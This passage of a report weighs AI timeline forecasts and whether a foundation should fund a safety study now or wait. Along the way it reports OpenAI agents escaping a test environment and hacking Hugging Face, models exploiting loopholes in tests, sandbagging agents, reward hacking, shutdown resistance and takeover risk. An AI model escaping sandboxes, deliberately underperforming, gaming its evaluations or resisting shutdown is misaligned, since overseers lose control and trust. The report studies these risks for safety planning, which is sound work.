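The October estimate matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and at 38% it would be seven minutes. Naam's figure is therefore about right but far from precise.

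Naam's comparison with benchmarks is shakier. METR timed people who were generally skilled but new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the company's code, this difference alone could shrink the gaps from 33 and 41 times to about three and four times. The benchmark figures are also extrapolations, based on the rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points doubles the time horizon.

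At 80% success, the horizon in the table barely moved, which supports Naam's claim of a widening gap. At 50%, it grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, whereas METR's doubling time of 129 days would have given about 3.1-fold growth. On these figures, agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones, though a change in the tasks researchers delegate could have produced the same pattern.

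### Short horizons and large speed-ups

An unreliable agent can still save a lot of time if its failures are cheap. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends 15 minutes on instructions and checking, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. At OpenAI's success rate of 46%, the researcher spends an average of

0.25 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.87 hours,

which is 1.6 times as fast as working alone. For a six-hour task with a 35% success rate, the speed-up is still 1.4. Both tasks are many times longer than the 80% horizon. A researcher can also run several agents at once, as more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers did by mid-October, and do something else while they work.

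The speed-up depends heavily on how long supervision takes. If instructions and checking take 83 minutes instead of 15, the gain on the three-hour task disappears. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Researchers who skip the checks will appear faster until the mistakes surface. The foundation's proposed study of when people stop noticing such mistakes is therefore relevant to how fast AI research can safely go.

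Naam's figures are therefore compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. They are better evidence against the idea that AI can already do research without people, because nobody would catch an unsupervised system's failures. If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, full automation would come about 21 months later than the benchmarks suggest, at METR's doubling time, but a company's research could speed up considerably before then.

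How fast finished models improve is a more direct test of acceleration than horizons or hours of agent use. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, according to iXBT. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024, although the two periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ. Google's index, built from 92 tests, has risen about 30% faster since April 2026, but the difference is not statistically significant. iXBT reports that Google attributes its newest model's above-trend score to more investment and computing power, not to help from AI.

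Both increases are well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. But most of the growth in agent use at OpenAI came after May, and research takes months to show up in a finished model. If agents are making a large difference there, the first clear sign should appear in 2027's models.

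## Who expects a sharp rise

The people most convinced that AI progress is about to speed up are a fairly small group of forecasters and safety researchers. In November 2026, several of them moved their forecasts forward by one to three years. Experts outside this group have mostly expected slower progress. Most of the public thinks AI is moving too fast, but that doesn't mean they expect it to speed up.

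### The forecasts of late 2026

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in mid-August that the AI Futures Project's forecasts had hardly changed. They had changed a great deal by *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which came out on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic. The November update said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development down. That milestone is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

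The new forecast starts from METR's estimates, which imply that AI's help alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues projected this forward in several ways. One method extends the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Even with no further acceleration, it predicts a superhuman AI researcher between July and September 2027. Extending people's own estimates of how much AI multiplies their labour gives mid-2028. The project's full model gives February 2027 when limited to simulated histories that match the 1.7 figure, and a later date when they must also match a slower pace in May. These dates are more than a year apart, although the methods use overlapping data.

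Similar warnings soon appeared in the defence press. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop.

In his Hinton Lectures in November, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks the odds of this would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower, and said that any number is a subjective opinion because it can't be calculated from a model or past cases. His earlier argument for a slow takeoff was about how abrupt the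 change would be, so it does not conflict with expecting the change soon.

Two Google DeepMind founders give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they define it differently. Demis Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, including the ability to come up with something like general relativity. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that his estimate was five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May, and two or three years away in October. Shane Legg sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave this even odds by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun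 safety controls, FT reports* says he kept to that forecast in September.

Hassabis's definition is close to Legg's full AGI, which Legg forecasts for about 2031 to 2034. Hassabis now says 2028 or 2029, so the two founders seem to agree on a date only if one ignores how each defines AGI.

None of these milestones requires a hockey stick. Steady progress could reach AGI in 2028 if AI is already close enough. Christiano and the AI Futures Project do expect progress to speed up, because AI will do more of the research.

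### Experts who expect slower progress

The AI critic Gary Marcus expects no AGI this decade. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he accepts Hassabis's definition of AGI but sides with Hassabis's older, longer estimate of when it will arrive, because current systems are so far from inventing new theories or new kinds of art.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better guide to typical expert opinion. It regularly surveys over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert forecast in the April and May 2026 wave was for AGI to arrive by 2050. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it is commercially available, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile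 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

A superhuman AI researcher that a company kept to itself would not count, so the 2027 and 2050 forecasts are about different events. But different definitions can hardly explain a 23-year gap, especially since the AI Futures Project thinks AI that beats experts at nearly everything could follow such a researcher within months. The question also asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than its arrival. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute had already revised its report on an earlier question of this kind, after critics objected to how it had presented the answers.

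On average, the panel's experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as agriculture did, and an 11% chance that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. Together, that is roughly a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture. But the survey closed on 11 May, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report, and the panel might answer differently now.

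Few surveys cover a sudden speed-up. The closest is the pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report*, whose median forecasts were 20% or lower. Many experts therefore take the possibility seriously, but few call it likely next year. Mother Jones found that even among people who fear extreme risks from AI, the consensus is that those risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

### What the public thinks

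In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

People who call AI progress "too fast" are comparing today's pace with the pace they would like, which is different from predicting that it will accelerate. A truck driver who fears for his job may find even steady progress too fast, while someone else may expect rapid progress and welcome it. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, told the pollsters' reporters that AI speeds up on its own once it gets going, and that the speed doesn't really bother her.

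The dates of the polls also suggest that the two beliefs are separate. In February, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63%, almost the same as AP-NORC's figure in October. The public's answer barely changed in a year when forecasters changed their minds a lot. Members of the public on the LEAP panel also expect AI to have less impact than the experts do.

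In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, a majority expected someone to develop superhuman AI eventually, and nearly three-quarters wanted advanced AI to develop slowly under heavy regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. These polls show support for caution, which may help a funder of safety research, but they are not evidence about when capability will rise.

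### How earlier forecasts turned out

Famous researchers have been wrong about AI for a long time. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) begins with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who in 1958 expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. The archive lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so it doesn't show how often experts are wrong.

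Recent predictions by company leaders have a mixed record. By September 2026, only one of the five settled forecasts in the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had come true. The misses include Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger covers the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and a forecast that comes true a year late counts as a miss.

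Across a broader set of forecasts, people underestimated AI progress more often than they overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what different groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, followed by AI experts. For example, most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

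The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI solved Navier–Stokes 28 years before that. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

These mistakes are a reason to discount the LEAP panel's forecast of 2050, but they don't show that 2027 is right. Most of the forecasts Todd scored concern benchmarks and revenue. On GDP and employment, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects by now. A superhuman AI researcher falls somewhere between a benchmark and an economic effect, since it has to do a whole job and not only pass tests.

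There is also no obvious group to trust instead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance and experts gave it 3%. Those numbers look low today, but the deadline is still three years away. The institute's accuracy report found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions, from several fields, that had settled by mid-2025. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and found none especially reliable.

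### Dates that moved later and then earlier

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later and then earlier. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a takeoff in 2027, which they considered the most likely year. Their medians were somewhat later, because a few very late possibilities push the median later without changing which year is most likely. *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved the date earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than he had assumed.

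| When | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. An automated coder should come before a superhuman AI researcher, so the forecasts have moved further than the table shows.

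Other forecasters moved in the same directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* finds that individual forecasters generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, and later in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In January, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, explained the later dates in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) by saying that people had noticed how uneven AI's abilities were and how much inertia the real world had. After the disappointing reception of GPT-5, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan went further, according to Lovely's *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, and called the idea of imminent AGI practically disproved, a judgement that looked wrong within a year.

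Forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but if they can predict the direction of their next revision, they should make it now. If a whole community moves its forecasts later and then earlier, it may be reacting too strongly to the latest models.

In January, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo's forecast as "around 2030", within the period when starting the three-year study early would help. By November, he was forecasting a date two years before the study could finish. The November forecast makes AI safety look more urgent to the foundation, but this particular study less useful.

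The original scenario was nevertheless fairly accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The November update puts AI's contribution to the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario, so the feedback loop was apparently ahead of schedule even though capability was behind.

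### Shared evidence, friends and employers

The November forecasts draw on much of the same evidence, so they are less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their single biggest source. If five forecasters each move their date after reading the same report, and the report is wrong, all five will be wrong.

The forecasters also know each other. Mother Jones points out that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and has issued similar warnings. One co-author of METR's report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires staff in this position to step aside, and acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to the companies' employees. Such ties make it easier for a group to share an assumption that nobody challenges, though they don't make a forecast wrong, and people close to the work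 may notice changes first.

Company leaders have money and reputations at stake. Predicting imminent AGI can attract investors and staff, though it can also invite regulation. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, so his public statements are not purely forecasts.

Insiders may also know things that outsiders don't. Kokotajlo wrote in April that some company researchers he respected expected automated AI research even sooner than he did, and said so both privately and publicly. Someone who only wanted publicity would have less reason to say it in private. He gave their view limited weight because many other researchers expected it later. METR's findings at Anthropic later suggested that the optimists had some basis for their view, but OpenAI's more detailed data showed only a small increase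 in the pace of its models. It is therefore risky to generalize from one company's private information to the whole industry.

### Whether the November shift was justified

The case for the shift is that the data contradicted expectations the forecasters had stated in advance. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Forecasters should change their forecast when something their model rated that unlikely seems to have happened. The forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 had also mostly been too slow.

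How far to move depends on how well the report distinguishes a real speed-up from a mistaken one. Suppose a forecaster starts at 4%, and METR would be four times as likely to report such a result if the speed-up were real. The probability rises to

(0.04 × 4)/(0.04 × 4 + 0.96) ≈ 14%.

The report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up were real as if it were not to raise the probability to 50%. That ratio is hard to justify when Anthropic redacted the report's most informative evidence. But a forecaster who had never fully trusted the model might have started at 15%, and the same evidence, four times as likely if the speed-up were real, would raise that to 41%. Lifland and colleagues also had other evidence, but they had not worked out why their model failed, and they published quickly because they thought the matter urgent.

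Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the shift was overdue for some people and excessive for others. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months, so anyone who believed them should not have needed METR to confirm it. But he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility.

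His position fits the public evidence better than the AI Futures Project's, because outsiders cannot check how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI, and OpenAI's figures do not yet show anything similar. Even a chance well below one half would be large enough to affect what a funder does. Mowshowitz warns equally against plans that assume nothing decisive will happen in 2027 and plans that fail if nothing does. The foundation's study would still be useful if nothing decisive happened in 2027, but projects that could finish before then are also needed.

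## Reasons to start safety research early, and reasons to wait

A foundation that can't tell when AI capability will start to rise sharply may prefer to keep its $5 million until the signs are clearer. Waiting would be sensible if clear signs come early enough, if research can catch up afterwards, or if work done now would soon be out of date.

### The evidence dilemma

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), and the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, both describe an "evidence dilemma". The DeepMind paper applies the term to research, where people have to prepare protections against severe harm before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would cause it, because they can't wait for the harm to happen first. The *International AI Safety Report* applies it to policymakers, who may entrench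 measures that don't work if they act too early, and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

Acting too early does less harm in research than in law. A law that requires a useless test may stay in force for decades, whereas a grant for a useless study runs out. Research fields can also keep using unhelpful methods because students learn them from their supervisors, but a single three-year grant is unlikely to cause that.

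Shah and colleagues handle the dilemma by concentrating on risks where they can foresee how the necessary abilities would arise, and leaving the novel risks of superintelligence for later. Because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, they prefer "anytime" protections, which a developer can quickly add to existing training methods. Some other approaches might offer stronger guarantees but not be ready in time.

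Their plan also assumes that capability won't leap far ahead without a similar leap in inputs such as computing power and research effort. Capability can still rise very fast in calendar time. If AI automates AI research, they expect to have very little time to notice problems and react.

Waiting may not bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

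### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there will be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no event beforehand that makes everyone realize it is time to act. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded. In five of eight groups of three, nobody did, and when a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the rate fell to 10%. Yudkowsky attributes this to people not wanting to look frightened. A fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, and he expects nothing to do the same for AI.

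Yudkowsky pointed out that people close to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky chose these examples because they are striking, so they don't show how often experts make this mistake. Todd provides broader evidence from recent AI, where most groups of forecasters underestimated progress. Critics had accused Todd of believing company hype in March 2025, but his forecasts also turned out too slow.

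Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, replied that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires. People often ignore them, and in a filmed version of the smoke experiment a group stayed in the room while an alarm rang. Grace thinks concern usually grows through accumulating evidence, discussion and a few people willing to risk embarrassment. For example, countries agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals without waiting for anything like an alarm. Grace accepts that people underreact when others are watching, so society may respond too slowly, but a slow response is better than the paralysis Yudkowsky fears.

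### The warnings of 2026

There were plenty of warnings in 2026. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source community for AI. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. The mathematical results and METR's findings at Anthropic followed in the autumn.

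According to Pointer, major AI companies made a voluntary agreement with the White House that provides for reviews by their own staff and by outsiders. The Los Angeles Times reports that even leaders of frontier companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. But President Trump opposed this because of competition with China, and Pointer judged that none of the bills in Congress was likely to advance soon.

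So far, warnings have not produced agreement, as Yudkowsky predicted, but people have acted without it, as Grace said they could. The reaction still came too late for some research. If the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, the incident in July came six to eighteen months beforehand, which is enough time for a short project but not for a three-year study.

The public was worried long before these events. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In December 2025, Fox News found that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. The polls used different questions, so their results don't form a trend. They do suggest that before 2026 society lacked a way to turn concern into safeguards more than it lacked concern.

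A warning also has to lead to the right action. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which favours halting frontier development, lists the conditions for this. The event has to come in time and be sudden, vivid and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and someone has to have a workable response ready.

The break-in at Hugging Face meets some of these conditions, since OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, but it disrupted few people's lives. By contrast, the attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 caused fuel shortages and panic buying, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's control systems. A more damaging attack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security community. Even Covid-19, which caused 15 to 35 million excess deaths, led to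 surprisingly little preparation for the next pandemic.

For a research funder, the most relevant condition is that a response be ready. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people can use a warning only if they have already prepared. After a serious accident, a company or government would probably adopt whatever safeguard already existed, even a poor one. Expecting a warning is therefore also a reason to finish some research beforehand.

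### Ord's five considerations

In his 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk, Ord describes one effect that favours late work and four that favour early work.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what work a distant danger will require. Someone who starts early may pick the wrong danger or the wrong approach, do what others would have done anyway, or struggle for years with a problem that later tools make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

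Course setting means working out which direction to take, and changing direction is worth more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement is any lasting gain in ability, such as from earning a degree or running an organisation better. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, for example by recruiting people or investing money. Ord thought one hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

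Of these effects, Ord was least certain about serial depth, the need to complete some steps in order. He didn't know how many years ahead such work has to begin, and the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded that the decade after 2014 should go mainly to course setting, self-improvement and growth, and that most research on specific risks should come later. He thought there was a lot of time, because the median expert in a survey from that period gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

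The same reasoning gives a different answer in December 2026. If a research community grows by 25% a year, one hour of work becomes about two hours after three years, and takes about 21 years to become a hundred. A funder who expects AI capability to turn sharply upward soon therefore gains much less from growth than Ord's estimate suggests, and has more reason to pay for direct research.

The case for waiting is weaker too. Suppose the value of research grows by the same percentage each year and increases tenfold over the 25 to 35 years Ord had in mind. A two-year delay then makes research only 14% to 20% more valuable. AI now changes much faster than it did in 2014, so the foundation would probably gain more than this by waiting two years, but hardly the full tenfold increase.

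An online forum reposted the essay, originally from the Global Priorities Project, twelve years after its publication, and the editor asked readers whether the past decade's resources had gone to the right places. One replied that the community still had too little talent and had repeatedly drained resources from its good sources of growth. That is one reader's opinion, but a field under pressure can easily neglect training because the benefits come later.

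### A research programme in five steps

Suppose a group wants to detect AI agents that deliberately do poor work while appearing to try. It plans five steps, each needing the result of the one before. In these invented figures, "waiting" is time that money can't shorten, such as the months needed to observe a detector in use. "Shareable work" is the time one team would need for tasks that additional teams could take over.

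| Step | Waiting (months) | Shareable work (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build test models that are known to hold back | 3 | 5 |
| 2. Find signs inside the models that they are holding back | 2 | 4 |
| 3. Build a detector and test it on models trained to evade it | 3 | 3 |
| 4. Try the detector on real work at a company | 8 | 2 |
| 5. Write a standard and train inspectors to apply it | 4 | 2 |

If *m* equally good teams share the work perfectly, the programme takes

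*T* = 20 + 16/*m* months.

One team needs 36 months and ten teams need about 22, but no amount of funding can bring the total below 20. If the five steps didn't depend on one another, an unlimited number of teams could finish in eight months, the waiting time of the fourth step. The dependencies therefore add a year that more money can't remove. A funder who waits for a warning before starting needs at least 20 months' notice.

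Real researchers could partly get around this by recruiting the company for the trial while they were still building the test models, or by starting several versions of a later step before knowing which one they would need. A large late budget would help pay for those versions, though much of the money would go to ones that nobody uses. Partial results can also be useful, since a detector that has passed the third step may be better than nothing even if no company has tried it.

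### The costs of starting too late

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, argues on its website for starting safety research early. It acknowledges that the earlier researchers start, the more likely they are to misdirect their efforts, but it holds that starting too late is much worse than starting too early.

MIRI's claim, like the similar one in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, comes without an estimate of either cost, so it can't settle whether a single grant is worth making. If the foundation spends $5 million on an early project, it can't spend the same money on a better one in 2028. Waiting causes harm only if the early project would have made a difference. MIRI claims that *V* is far larger than *C*, but the earlier inequality, *p* × *q* × *V* > *C*, can still fail if *p* or *q* is small.

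MIRI's main argument is that faster AI progress would leave less time between the arrival of informative systems and the date by which safeguards must work. Researchers learn most from AI that resembles the systems they will have to make safe. Suppose that, at the current pace, such AI would appear three years before the dangerous systems. If progress became three times as fast, the gap would shrink to one year. The main attraction of waiting is that later research would be well informed, but a speed-up leaves less time to do that research.

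Interest in safety may grow as powerful AI gets closer, which would make up for some of the time lost by waiting. MIRI replies that investment in capability could grow too, and that very capable systems would have an incentive to appear safe, so the work might seem less necessary when it mattered most. Researchers might also hand some of the work to AI, though MIRI expects making this possible in time to take a special effort.

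### What carried over from earlier research

Starting early helps only if the results still apply later. Three earlier lines of work fared very differently.

In the early 2010s, MIRI and a few academics studied idealised agents. They asked questions such as how a machine that reasons by logical proof could trust a successor it designs, and how to build a machine that would let people switch it off. Today's models learn from text and feedback, and nobody writes their goals down as a formula, so the theorems have had little use in training them. The concepts have lasted better than the theorems, and safety researchers still worry that an AI system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off. They now test models for this behaviour.

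The theorists also had no way to study some features of today's models. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that the current way of building AI may be unusually safe because models trained on human writing learn a lot about human values, an idea that researchers in 2012 could hardly have tested.

Learning from human feedback carried over much more directly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Legg, showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a game and asked which behaviour was better. They trained a second model to predict these choices by giving each clip a score *r*. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

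*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

This has the same form as the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a clip that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of their comparisons. The researchers then used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody had known how to specify in code.

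Five years later, developers were using essentially the same method to train chatbots, with pairs of answers instead of pairs of clips. The method still had a known weakness. In one of the early experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. A model trained on human approval can likewise learn to give answers that look right to people who can't check them. This is one reason Shah and colleagues put so much emphasis on "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge what other AI has done.

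The benefit of this early start is harder to judge. Companies wanted helpful chatbots and might have developed the method anyway. Ord gives this kind of possibility as one reason to discount early work. The method also made AI products more useful, which probably attracted investment in capability.

Interpretability falls in between, because only some of the early work carried over to language models. In the 2010s, researchers studied networks that recognise images and found units that respond to curves, fur or dogs' heads. A catalogue of these units helps little with a language model. Researchers also found the individual units of language models harder to interpret, so they developed new methods of separating a model's activity into meaningful parts. But they kept the basic approach of finding a meaningful part, changing it and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. Some of the same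 people went on to lead the work on language models. Shah and colleagues now count interpretability among the techniques that can strengthen other protections.

These cases suggest that work on learning systems lasts better than work that relies on a guess about how people will build AI, and that skills and concepts last better than detailed results. But these are famous cases, and the average early project probably carried over less well. The successes also came while AI remained based on neural networks, so a sharp rise that brought a new kind of AI would be a harder test of whether early work lasts.

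A faster rise also shortens the useful life of a finding. Suppose a finding about models stays true until capability has doubled six times. It lasts two years if capability doubles every four months, but only one year if capability doubles every two months. At the faster rate, a three-year project could be out of date long before it ended.

### Planning for a fast or a slow takeoff

In another essay on timing, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt say they think a slow takeoff would probably turn out better than a fast one. Safety researchers would have time to study the systems that matter, which could make their work several times more valuable. The danger would also be obvious to many more people, who might do hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before.

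An additional early project matters more in a fast takeoff because less other safety work would be done. Suppose each doubling of total safety work adds the same amount to the chance of success. If the world does 100 projects in a fast takeoff and 10,000 in a slow one, one more project is worth about 100 times as much in the fast one. Even if the chance of a fast takeoff is only 10%, about 92% of the project's expected value comes from that possibility. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that it may be reasonable for people doing direct technical work to assume a fast takeoff.

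If a fast takeoff leaves too little time for any amount of work to succeed, an extra project adds nothing and the calculation fails. A reader raised a similar objection in the discussion under the essay, and the reply was that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so the correction to the calculation should be modest.

A project chosen on this assumption also has to be short enough to finish before a fast takeoff begins.

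Strategy is different because strategic choices can affect how fast takeoff is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of AI modelled on the brain. If a fast takeoff were certain, such AI would be a bad choice because it would be hard to understand and control. But an AI that is hard to understand might also be slower at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would miss that advantage.

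Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that in a slow takeoff, people worried about extreme risks should look for problems that companies would otherwise neglect. AI would already be important to the economy before AGI arrived, and many safety problems would appear in ordinary products, so companies would work on those problems for their own reasons. In a fast takeoff, the danger would never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, and Shlegeris expected the people already worried about it to do most of the research.

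Shlegeris had come to think that companies would use simple versions of several proposed safety methods without encouragement, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. So far, industry has behaved much as his slow-takeoff view predicts. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025.

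Critics replied that companies have an incentive to fix only problems that customers can see. If a news feed annoys its users, the company will change it, but it may never hear about a harm that nobody connects with the feed. Training a model until it stops making visible mistakes could leave hidden ones in place. Another objection was that companies might solve each problem with a patch that is useless for the next system. These objections are compatible with Shlegeris's advice, because companies may neglect hidden problems and lasting solutions.

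### Short timelines and leverage

In a January 2026 note that it describes as rough, Forethought disagrees that people who expect AGI soon should plan mainly for an early arrival. Many of them conclude that they should, because fewer people are prepared for an early arrival and the risk is higher. The note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each, it considers "leverage", the good that a given effort would do if that date turned out to be right.

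If automation comes later, safety researchers have more time to recruit colleagues, understand the problem and start larger projects. Governments also have more time to prepare, which leaves less for any one funder to add. The date also affects how much good it does to avoid an AI takeover, because other things can still go wrong afterwards. Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30–50% more if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because an early date makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. On those figures, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

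Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once may well meet that standard and should focus on early dates. Funders probably can't meet it, because new organisations and newly trained staff would not be ready by 2027. Forethought therefore thinks funders have more leverage over takeover risk in the 2035 case. The estimates rest on contestable judgements, including how much worse the future would be if China had more influence over it.

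Leverage also doesn't account for how likely each date is. If a grant would do three times as much good in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case, but the funder thinks 2027 is three times as likely, the two cases carry equal weight. The November 2026 forecasts therefore shift some weight towards early dates even if Forethought's estimates are right.

If automation arrived in 2027, the foundation's study would come too late. Detailed plans for applying existing safety techniques could be ready by then, and Forethought considers such plans most valuable if timelines are short. If automation came later, the people who wrote the plans could move on to longer projects.

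## Whether AI can do the safety research later

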